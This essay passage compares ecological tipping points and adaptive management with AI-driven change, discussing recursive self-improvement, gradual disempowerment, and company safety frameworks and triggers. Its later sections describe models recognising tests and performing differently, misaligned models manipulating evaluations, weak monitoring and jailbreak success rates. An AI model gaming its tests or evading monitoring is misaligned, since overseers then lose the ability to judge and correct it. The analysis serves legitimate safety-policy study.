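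Earlier models assumed that managers could either do whatever they liked or not adapt at all. Horan and colleagues instead varied the rules. Under strong institutions, which take account of how people respond, the bad regime could cease to exist. Under intermediate institutions, the rules and the ecology together determined whether a threshold existed and what it was like. Under weak institutions, the threshold could also disappear, leaving only the bad regime. Fenichel told ASU News that removing crayfish would probably waste money if anglers kept catching too many fish.

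The phosphorus model used earlier (not the one in the crayfish study) shows how behaviour can remove a threshold. With b = 0.52, a fixed inflow of 0.08 turns the lake green. Suppose that a fertiliser tax rises with the phosphorus in the water, so that farmers cut the inflow by 0.15 for each unit of x:

inflow = 0.08 − 0.15x

This has the same effect as raising b from 0.52 to 0.67. Above about 0.65 the model has no threshold, so the lake now settles at x ≈ 0.15 and stays clear. If people instead lose interest in a dirty lake and let the inflow rise by 0.03 for each unit of x, the effect is the same as lowering b to 0.49. Once the lake turned green, it would stay green even if the fixed part of the inflow fell to zero.

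To manage the system without locating the threshold, a manager needs the authority to change what people do and some idea of how strongly they will respond. In this lake, a response weaker than about 0.13 would leave the threshold in place. The response also has to be quick, which is unlikely where soil keeps leaking phosphorus for decades. Fenichel and Horan (2016), in *Tinbergen and tipping points*, later asked whether policy might create some thresholds. This work is theoretical, so it can't show how often real institutions remove a threshold.

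### Adaptive pathways

Any of these measures can become inadequate as the climate or the population changes. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, proposed a method for planning the replacements in advance. They illustrated it with the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. The main steps are:

1. Define success in numbers. For the IJsselmeer, this meant no floods for 100 years and a water shortage no more than once in ten years, without harm to nature.
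2. List the possible actions.
3. Work out the conditions under which each action would stop meeting the targets, and when this would happen in several scenarios. Haasnoot and colleagues call the date an action's "sell-by date".
4. Join the actions into pathways, so that another can take over when one reaches its sell-by date.
5. Choose signposts, which are the things to monitor, and triggers, which are the levels at which a stated action must follow.
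6. Decide what to do now, including whatever will keep the later actions possible.

They use "adaptation tipping point" to mean the point at which an action stops being adequate, which marks the failure of a plan but need not involve a regime shift. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Action | Adequate until | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the present system more flexibly | 2030–2040 | little or none |
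| Raise the lake to +0.1 m | 2050–2060 | little or none |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | low |
| Raise the lake to +0.6 m | 2070–2090 | low |
| Raise the lake to +1.1 m in spring | after 2100 | moderate |
| Grow crops that tolerate salt or drought | after 2100 | moderate |

Using water more efficiently is a good first step because people who disagree about later steps could all accept it. A large rise in the lake's level isn't necessary before 2080, but houses built outside the dikes could make one impossible, so the government could restrict building there now. When sluices need maintenance anyway, engineers could rebuild them to cope with a higher lake.

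The dates came largely from expert judgement and depend heavily on the target. Experts had expected the present system to last about 30 years, but newer modelling suggested it would last about 50 if a shortage once in ten years was acceptable. Policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to tell when an action has failed.

Most actions also have to start before the sell-by date, because they take time. For a driver that grows steadily,

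trigger level = safe level − yearly growth × years needed to act

Suppose runoff into the lake with the 6.7-tonne limit grows by 0.2 tonnes a year. Managers measure the runoff directly, so there is no detection delay. With the other delays assumed earlier, the sewage plant needs four years and the farms need 22. The trigger is therefore 5.9 tonnes for the plant but only 2.3 for the farms, which is less than a quarter of the level at which the lake is expected to turn green.

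Haasnoot and colleagues warn that a trigger based on extremes, such as peak river flows, may come too late because natural variation hides the trend. Sea level, population and the area of farmland change more gradually and are easier to track.

### The Thames Estuary plan

London has used a plan of this kind since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river, closes to keep out dangerously high tides. Every five years, the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, reviews signposts such as sea level, the number of homes and the condition of the defences. It updates the whole plan every ten years, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the first full revision.

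| Deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide on the Barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The date for raising the walls upstream depends on how often the Thames Barrier closes. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* says that frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance and make the gates less reliable. Higher walls upstream would let the Barrier stay open on more high tides. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports concern that the Barrier may again have to close 50 times in a year, which its designers did not intend.

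Accounts differ on why the date moved. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising about as fast as projected in the original plan, and attributes the change to more frequent closures. The Environment Agency's press release cites accelerating sea level rise and better climate models. If the first account is right, counting closures revealed a problem that measuring sea level alone would have missed.

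The date of the Barrier decision, by contrast, changed because the agency now allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20. It still wants the new arrangement working by 2070. It also raised the planning time for the downstream defences from five years to between 10 and 15, so planning for the 2040 deadline has to start by 2030 at the latest.

Keeping options open costs money. In 2012 the Environment Agency favoured two options for the Thames Barrier, but it now intends to keep all seven available until it decides. Its *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the estuary plan from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, including land for future defences. This is about 50% more than the 2012 estimate, partly because the defences are deteriorating faster than expected. The agency expects flood risk to grow in some outer parts of the estuary, and it plans to help people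 there cope.

Lead time remains the weak point. RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that London will need a new Thames barrier 20 years earlier than planned. If it is needed by 2050, a project that takes 30 years should have started in 2020.

Managing floods on the Thames is easier than managing a lake with a hidden threshold, because engineers know how high the walls are and a gauge shows how far the water is from the top. The lake's manager has to base triggers for action on a guess about the threshold, and an adaptation pathway gives little protection if the lake can turn green between two reviews.

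### How far precaution should go

Farmers told to stay below 6.7 tonnes could object that the same reasoning would support any limit. If nobody knows where the threshold is, it might always lie just below the present level, so a regulator could keep tightening the rules forever. The same reasoning could also be used to argue against the rules, since lost farm income might push a rural town past a threshold of its own.

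One reply is that precaution should depend on its cost and on whether the harm can be undone. The 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in Global Tipping Points, applies precaution to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and calls for "cost-effective measures".

In the example, if we ignore the weather, cutting runoff from 8 tonnes to 7 reduces the chance of crossing the threshold by 9.2 percentage points. Cutting the next tonne reduces it by 4.4 points, and the one after that by 1.7. If a green lake would cost 100 and each tonne cut costs 2, the manager should stop once runoff is down to 6 tonnes. If people could clear the lake again, so that a shift would cost only 20 in total, even the first cut would not be worthwhile.

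The reply is much weaker if nobody can say which thresholds are unlikely. If the threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20 tonnes, each tonne cut would reduce the risk by 5 percentage points, and the same calculation would lead the regulator to ban runoff altogether. The regulator therefore needs evidence about the low end of the range. A century of clear water at 5 tonnes would be a good reason not to cut below 5, provided that the threshold had not moved since.

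According to Global Tipping Points, cost–benefit analysis is of severely limited use for climate tipping points because nobody can adequately quantify their probabilities or harm. Regulators without such estimates can still compare how easy their restrictions are to undo. For a lake at risk from fertiliser runoff, a five-year freeze on newly fertilised land would do less damage than buying out the farms if the restriction proved unnecessary. But when the freeze expires, five years of clear water will be very weak evidence that the lake could have taken more runoff.

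## Whether change driven by AI has the structure of a regime shift

AI is changing quickly, but a quick change isn't necessarily a regime shift. For example, the lake with b = 0.7 turns murky over a small range of inflow, but a small cut in inflow clears it again.

Researchers have proposed at least three AI-driven changes that might behave more like the lake with b = 0.52, which stays green after a small cut. The table lists what each part of the lake would correspond to in each case.

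| | Sudden dangerous ability | AI research that speeds itself up | Growing dependence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Computing power, data and training methods | Share of research that AI does, and computing power | Cheaper and better AI, and competition |
| State | What models can do | Pace of AI progress | How much institutions still need people |
| Reinforcing feedback | Weak: during training, success breeds success | Better AI builds better AI sooner | Lost skills and bargaining power lead to more use of AI |
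| Supposed threshold | Reliability at which a whole task works | Each improvement brings the next one sooner | People can no longer do without AI or refuse it |
| Way back | Withdraw the model, unless copies are public | Slow the research, unless rivals carry on | Retrain people and rebuild institutions |
| What people can measure | Success on test tasks | Benchmark scores and share of work, mostly inside companies | Jobs, wages and skills, but hardly influence |

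### A sudden gain in a dangerous ability

The worry that AI models could gain dangerous abilities without warning, such as the ability to break into computer networks, owes much to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). In it, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks that small language models failed and larger ones could suddenly do. Smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored close to zero on arithmetic problems even as training computation increased over several orders of magnitude, but the score jumped in the version with 13 billion parameters.

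Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰). This rises to 12% at 90% accuracy per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. The score appears to jump even though the model is improving steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

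This argument is good on prediction but less reassuring about harm. A break-in that needs 20 correct steps fails if one step fails, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the victim. Partial credit is useful mainly as a warning, because a tester who scored each step would see progress while the model still failed almost every full attempt.

Later evidence suggests that some jumps are real. Many recent models are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Charlie O'Neill compared this learning to a phase transition. According to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that success on a single task may go from 0.5% to 90% while the average over dozens of tasks rises smoothly.

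A reinforcing feedback could explain such a jump. A model that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts has about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries, so training rarely produces a success to reward. At a 10% success rate, the chance is 81%. Early gains therefore speed up later ones. A smooth average can hide a jump in a single task, which is the problem the Stockholm group raised about pooled lakes. If the dangerous ability is one task among fifty, the average will hardly move when that ability appears.

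Practical use of AI can also change abruptly without an abrupt change in the models. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that the coding models released in November 2025 were only incrementally better but crossed an "invisible capability line" and could then solve many harder problems.

Such a jump is hard to tell from a fast trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the figure rose from about five hours to about 12 within two and a half months. But the test had nearly run out of hard enough tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to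 66 hours, so the improvement could have been anywhere from slight to thirteenfold. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research had also become harder to measure.

These findings concern mathematics, coding and general research skills, but there is no obvious reason why harmful skills should arrive more smoothly. The findings support a steep response more than a regime shift, because a company can remove the ability by going back to an older model. But once a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are public, nobody can recall every copy. The irreversible step is then the release, which people can see and control, rather than reaching a hidden level of computing power.

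### AI research that speeds up AI research

This proposal has the clearest feedback of the three. If AI does research that produces better AI, each generation can help build the next one sooner. People call the extreme case an intelligence explosion or recursive self-improvement.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that each doubling of its ability doubles the speed of research. Because the easy discoveries come first, each doubling takes more research than the one before. Progress speeds up if it takes less than twice as much, and slows down if it takes more. With invented numbers, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes 1.5/2, or three-quarters, as long. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 9, 7 and 5 months. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research, the first three take about 12, 15 and 19 months, even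 though AI is doing all the work.

The threshold is at a factor of 2, where the extra research needed cancels the extra speed. Similarly, the lake's threshold is where extra recycling equals extra loss. But the AI threshold is a strength of feedback, which doesn't correspond to any single level of ability. Both factors may change as AI improves, so an explosion could begin and then die out.

People limit the speed of research as long as they do part of it. In a discussion of a model by Kwa, a commenter explains that if work other than coding took half of researchers' time and is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double output. If AI did a share f of the work instantly, research would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Most of the acceleration comes as the last human tasks disappear, so it would look abrupt even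 without feedback.

The evidence so far comes mostly from two companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The agents thus did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

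Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so part of the rise may reflect better choices of task. Success was also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. The most direct sign of the feedback comes from interviews with OpenAI's staff. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

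In August, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Even if Claude had done that 26% instantly, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast, not counting any speedup from Claude's help with work it did not lead.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's pace of progress from the inside and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.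 It adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the change to help from AI.

This is good evidence that the feedback exists, but much weaker evidence that it is strong enough for an explosion, because a single rise from 1 to 1.9 fits both of the cases above. To tell them apart, researchers would need to see whether the pace keeps rising over several more periods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and the conclusion depends mostly on that condition. Anthropic's safety framework also treats a doubled pace as a threshold, but the company chose that line, and the system need not behave differently after crossing it.

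METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. He adds that someone looking only at released models could reasonably argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Outsiders therefore lack the data they need to detect it, like people who can sample a lake's outflow but cannot see its owner's readings from the middle.

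In principle, people could reverse the shift by slowing the research, since its pace depends on computers they can turn off, but they would need control over everyone who could continue it. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), the alignment researcher Christiano warns that China could steal a company's model during an intelligence explosion. The company could then no longer slow down, even if it saw its own models going wrong. This rivalry would make the shift irreversible, regardless of the shape of the feedback.

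### Explosive and gradual views of progress

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, makes the case for an explosion in AI progress by analogy with mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research should be easier still, because companies mainly want methods that work and can test them by training a model. A patient search through known ideas could therefore produce much of the progress. For example, researchers had identified the central mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, before the 2017 paper that introduced it. One of Patel's friends thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

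The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either. This is a strong reply if the next advances in AI also depend on solving well-defined problems, but O'Neill doubts that they all will. 张 reports that O'Neill thinks further progress may need a fundamentally new method, which present models may be unable to invent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects poor judgement to keep limiting models. O'Neill and Schulman nevertheless found a tenfold rise in researchers' productivity within two years credible.

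In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two researchers disagreed about the strength of the feedback. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, yielding AI more competent than any human expert, above 50%. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts it at around 20%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of computers and data. Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify much confidence that the loop would run through many orders of magnitude before fizzling out. Kokotajlo expects AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research.

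They agreed that even the lower estimate is high enough to require a plan. By the arithmetic used for warning signals, a 20% chance of harm justifies any precaution that reliably prevents the harm and costs less than a fifth as much, so the difference between their estimates matters only for the most expensive measures.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy gradually, over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the products that companies build with them and from the time people take to adopt those products. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Testing and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

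Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before the advances of 2026, but those advances mostly concern methods and do not undermine their argument about adoption. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, observes that many people who are not very worried have come to expect general AI soon and a transformed world much later. To make the disagreement concrete, Cotra asks how many years of progress at the old pace fields such as batteries and robotics would make in one calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. The record in mathematics offers little evidence on this, because developing a battery requires laboratory work, unlike proving a theorem. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, also concedes that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work.

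Both views could be right about different systems. AI companies might pass a threshold while the rest of the economy was still adapting slowly, like the upper lake that shifts while the lower one stays clear. People watching the slow adoption would then get no warning of what was happening in the companies. Once much more capable AI arrived, institutions would have only as long to adjust as they took to adopt it. The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe would really protect them, though competition could shorten those delays.

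### Growing dependence on AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a slower danger that could arise without an intelligence explosion or a hostile AI. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to what people want. Each loss of human influence makes further losses more likely, because people with less economic power also have less influence over the laws that might protect them.

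*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) comes even closer to the language of regime shifts. It describes small disruptions that gradually weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In its main example, AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic needs. Holling similarly argued that fishing weakened the resilience of Lake Michigan's trout until the lamprey triggered their collapse. He had half a century of catch records, whereas the AI account describes a plausible pathway without measurements.

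Dependence can also be hard to reverse for quite ordinary reasons. Suppose an agency has 100 trained staff, of whom 10% leave each year, and five experienced people can train one newcomer a year. The agency adopts AI and keeps 20 staff. If the AI later proves unsuitable, those 20 can train four people a year while two leave, so the workforce grows by 10% a year and takes about 17 years to get back to 100. (The numbers are invented.)

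This is slow recovery, like that of the lakes after towns diverted their sewage, not hysteresis. The agency could also hire trainers from elsewhere. With hysteresis, something would keep the agency dependent on AI even after the original reason for using it had gone. For example, if every similar agency had made the same cut, the training colleges might have closed and young people might have chosen other careers. Nobody would then apply to an agency that wanted to go back.

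*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. The assumption matters because widespread job losses could provoke strikes, restrictive laws or a fall in the spending that pays for AI. Such reactions would counteract the driver and might stop the process well before any threshold. They would be weakest, however, in the case Kulveit and colleagues fear most, in which people have already lost the power to react.

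Of the three proposals, this one has the most plausible hysteresis and the least evidence for a threshold. People's influence could decline with each further use of AI, without any level beyond which the decline sustains itself. Statistics on wages or employment would capture only part of this decline, because people can keep their jobs and still lose influence. The Oldenburg group argued that ecosystem change can be serious without a threshold, and the same could be true here.

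### What complexity researchers take from the analogy

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) treats AI as a complex system, one with so many interacting parts that its behaviour is hard to infer from the parts alone. Training models on text written by other models can create feedback loops, and connecting AI to critical infrastructure such as power grids allows failures to spread. The paper draws on public health and climate policy, where governments also act under deep uncertainty, and proposes principles for when to intervene, how to design institutions, and what level of risk should trigger regulation.

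*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues that the difficulty of intervening in a system that adapts predates AI. It recommends methods from other fields, such as mapping feedbacks and simulating a policy before adopting it, but acknowledges that they need to be modified for AI.

The advice is sensible, but a system's complexity is not evidence that it has a threshold. Ecosystems are complex too, and researchers still dispute how many of them have thresholds. The parts of the advice that do not depend on a threshold are better supported. A safety margin helps only if there is a threshold to stay below, but an institution that can notice a problem early and act quickly is useful whether AI changes society abruptly or merely fast.

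### Where the analogy is weakest

When people didn't understand a lake well, the best evidence came from other lakes that had already collapsed. There is only one world economy, and it has never been through an intelligence explosion. Companies and countries might serve as separate cases, like the bays of a lake, but they copy one another. Schulman observed that many models with public weights learned from Claude's output and share its habits of language, so a hidden flaw could turn up in many of them at once. No leading company can serve as an untouched control for METR's estimate either, because its rivals also use AI in their research. Older technologies such as electricity offer another comparison, but the two sides disagree about whether AI resembles them.

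The lake's equation also stays the same while the inflow rises, whereas AI companies keep changing the methods that determine how AI develops. O'Neill compares progress in AI to the steady growth in the power of computer chips, which looks smooth but depends on many separate inventions. A feedback measured this year may belong to a training method that companies abandon next year. The simulated manager who turned a lake green was choosing between two fixed models, both wrong. For AI, nobody can list the candidate models with much confidence, and the tests that might distinguish them become less useful as AI systems improve.

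Sampling a lake does not change how it behaves, but an AI model may recognise a test and act differently during it. People adjust too. OpenAI's researchers learn which tasks to delegate, which raises the measured success rate. Anthropic's figure of 26% relies partly on ratings that Claude itself generated. Staff surveys are not much more reliable. In May 2026, METR judged that a survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people are poor at answering such questions accurately.

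Publishing a measurement of AI can strengthen the driver of change, whereas publishing a phosphorus reading from one lake does not add phosphorus to another. Anthropic told METR that it had removed evidence from the November assessment because the information could help other developers go faster.

These reactions can slow the change or speed it up. If a company slowed its research as the pace rose, that would work like the fertiliser tax that removed the model lake's threshold. If it spent more whenever a rival sped up, that would work like people losing interest in a dirty lake and letting the inflow grow.

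## Whether monitoring and triggers for AI can act in time

Three leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already manage their models in a way that resembles the adaptive management Holling and Walters described. Each has published a safety framework that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. The companies revise these frameworks as they learn.

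The frameworks rely on *if-then commitments*, an idea that Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company would first have to make the model hard to misuse or steal. People who disagree about whether such a model is coming can still agree on the promise, because it requires little of the company until one arrives.

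### Three versions of the cycle

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (one example) | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | A model can attack well-defended computer systems without human help | The least a model would need to be able to do to cause severe harm |
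| Test | A report on all the evidence every three to six months | Tests during development and before release | "Early warning evaluations" before a new model's first release |
| Safety margin | No fixed size | A "High" level below the "Critical" one | An "alert threshold" below each critical level |
| Required action | Publish an assessment of the risk; delay only in certain competitive situations | At High, add safeguards before release; at Critical, halt development until it has specified safeguards | Draw up a response plan, usually with safeguards before release |
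| Revision | Nine versions since September 2023 | Second version; in August 2026 OpenAI announced further changes | Four versions since May 2024 |

These thresholds mark the point at which the present safeguards stop being adequate, like the sell-by dates in the Dutch water plan. Unlike with a lake's thresholds, nothing has to change abruptly when a model passes one. A company can therefore learn that a model has crossed a threshold without harming anyone, as long as it tests the model before the model can do damage, but the manager of a lake has no such test.

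Anthropic's framework used to be closer to Karnofsky's formula. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. In February 2026 the company separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it does not promise to do alone. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

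Companies generally find it easier to promise to revise a framework than to stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 company policies that provide for updates but only eight that state conditions for halting.

### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI can advance so quickly that governments have to decide before they have much evidence. Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if governments wait for conclusive evidence, it may arrive too late to protect anyone.

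If-then commitments are an attempt to escape this dilemma by preparing early and paying later. Whether they succeed depends on how often the trigger works in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the next model will be dangerous, that safeguards cost 5 and always work, and that releasing a dangerous model without them costs 100. Adding the safeguards now costs 5 whatever happens. A company that waits for a trigger pays for them only if the model is dangerous. If the trigger works in time for 80% of dangerous models and never gives a false alarm, the expected cost is

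0.2 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100) = 4.8

This makes waiting slightly better than acting now. If the trigger works in time for only half of dangerous models, the expected loss from waiting rises to 10.5. Waiting and acting now are equal when the trigger works in time for about 79% of dangerous models. But if the chance of danger were 2%, waiting would be better even with a trigger that never worked, because the expected harm would be 2.

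People who disagree about waiting may therefore disagree about the danger, the trigger or both. For the trigger to work, the company has to detect the ability, decide to act and put safeguards in place, all within the lead time.

### Detecting a dangerous ability

Tests have given less definite answers than the companies expected. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. A large laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

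Anthropic added the relevant safeguards anyway. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain test, since a rule that applies when a company "cannot rule out" an ability will trigger earlier than one that requires proof. But once every new model triggers the rule, the company needs a harder test to learn which models are more dangerous.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act together, but found that its own uncertainty also weakened its case. In Barrett's experiments, uncertainty about a threshold similarly made groups less likely to act together.

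The threshold for AI research is especially hard to measure. Anthropic changed the definition in April and July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under one criterion, the threshold is crossed if the pace of progress doubles, AI research is a plausible cause, and further acceleration is likely. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's pace is too imprecise to show whether the company has met that criterion.

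OpenAI has two indicators for its Critical level of AI self-improvement. One is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The other, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, is producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. If it took four months at that speed to confirm that OpenAI had reached the Critical level, the company would by then have made progress that would have taken 20 months at the 2024 pace.

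A safety margin can make up for slow or infrequent tests, but it has to grow with the pace of progress. Anthropic's first framework required a sixfold margin between the warning level and the dangerous level, measured in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods that use it. In an example in its current framework, effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a sixfold increase would take about ten months. If a company tested after every fourfold increase, a model could fall just short of the warning level at one test and be about two months from the dangerous level at the next. If the pace doubled, so that effective compute grew 81-fold in a year, only about one month would remain.

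Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024. Google still uses alert thresholds, which are meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. It may test more often or move these thresholds if progress speeds up. Adjusting to the pace of progress is the right principle, but Google first has to notice the acceleration, and it does not say how large the margin should be.

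#### When a model recognises the test

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet its own recommendations on misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend), because such models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. If a model deliberately performs differently in tests, OpenAI's framework calls for a testing method that overcomes this, or else a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

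A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when the tests are meant to predict its behaviour. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and that a set of tests would expose such a model 90% of the time. A clean result lowers the chance that the model would misbehave to about 1%. If a misbehaving model has an 80% chance of recognising the tests and behaving well throughout, the tests expose it only 18% of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. More tests of the same kind would add little if the model recognised those too.

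In October, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models' misalignment causing a catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples missing from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

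METR's agreement is reassuring about July, but its reason for agreeing will weaken as the models improve. A lake manager would be in the same position if the water were clear only because the inflow was still low. The review also shows the value of outside reviewers who can see unpublished evidence, since anyone who read only the public report would have judged the monitoring too favourably.

### Deciding and acting

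In August 2026, OpenAI took a matter of days to go from testing a model to restricting work on it. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, reports that after a few days of tests the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

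On 18 August OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the run on 28 August and had concluded by 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

It is hard to say whether this trigger worked. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI describes a partial pause, during which some work continued under new controls. The company may have specified the safeguards quickly. But it wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged whether its safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders have little to check the result against. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier critique of the 2025 version, concluded that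 the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and pointed out that its sections on safeguards generally do not state a level of assurance.

OpenAI published results from tests in which people or programs tried to trick its models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, OpenAI adds other protections, including separate programs that look for misuse and limits on who can use the most advanced abilities.

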